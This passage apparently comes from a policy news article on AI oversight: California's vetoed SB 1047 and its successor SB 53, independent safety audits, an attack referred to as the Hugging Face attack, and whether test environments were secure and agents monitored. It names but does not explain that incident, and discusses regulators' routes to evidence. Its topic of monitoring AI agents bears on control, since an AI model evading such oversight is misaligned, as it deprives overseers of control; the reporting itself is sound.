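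If audits were required, auditors would not need an invitation. SB 1047, an earlier California bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, would have required annual independent audits of leading developers' safety practices. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress called the risks hypothetical. Wiener now believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, still prefers a federal regulator.

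A yearly audit might not have prevented an attack that began and ended within days. But it could have checked in advance whether the test environment was secure and whether anyone was watching the agents, the two things that METR and Redwood had agreed not to judge.

The AI Office can already demand access to a model. An insider's report or a panel alert could help it decide where to use that power, so these routes are more promising than the public complaint tool for failures inside a company. But getting the evidence may still be slow. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and according to his lawsuit the company responded with already public material, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.
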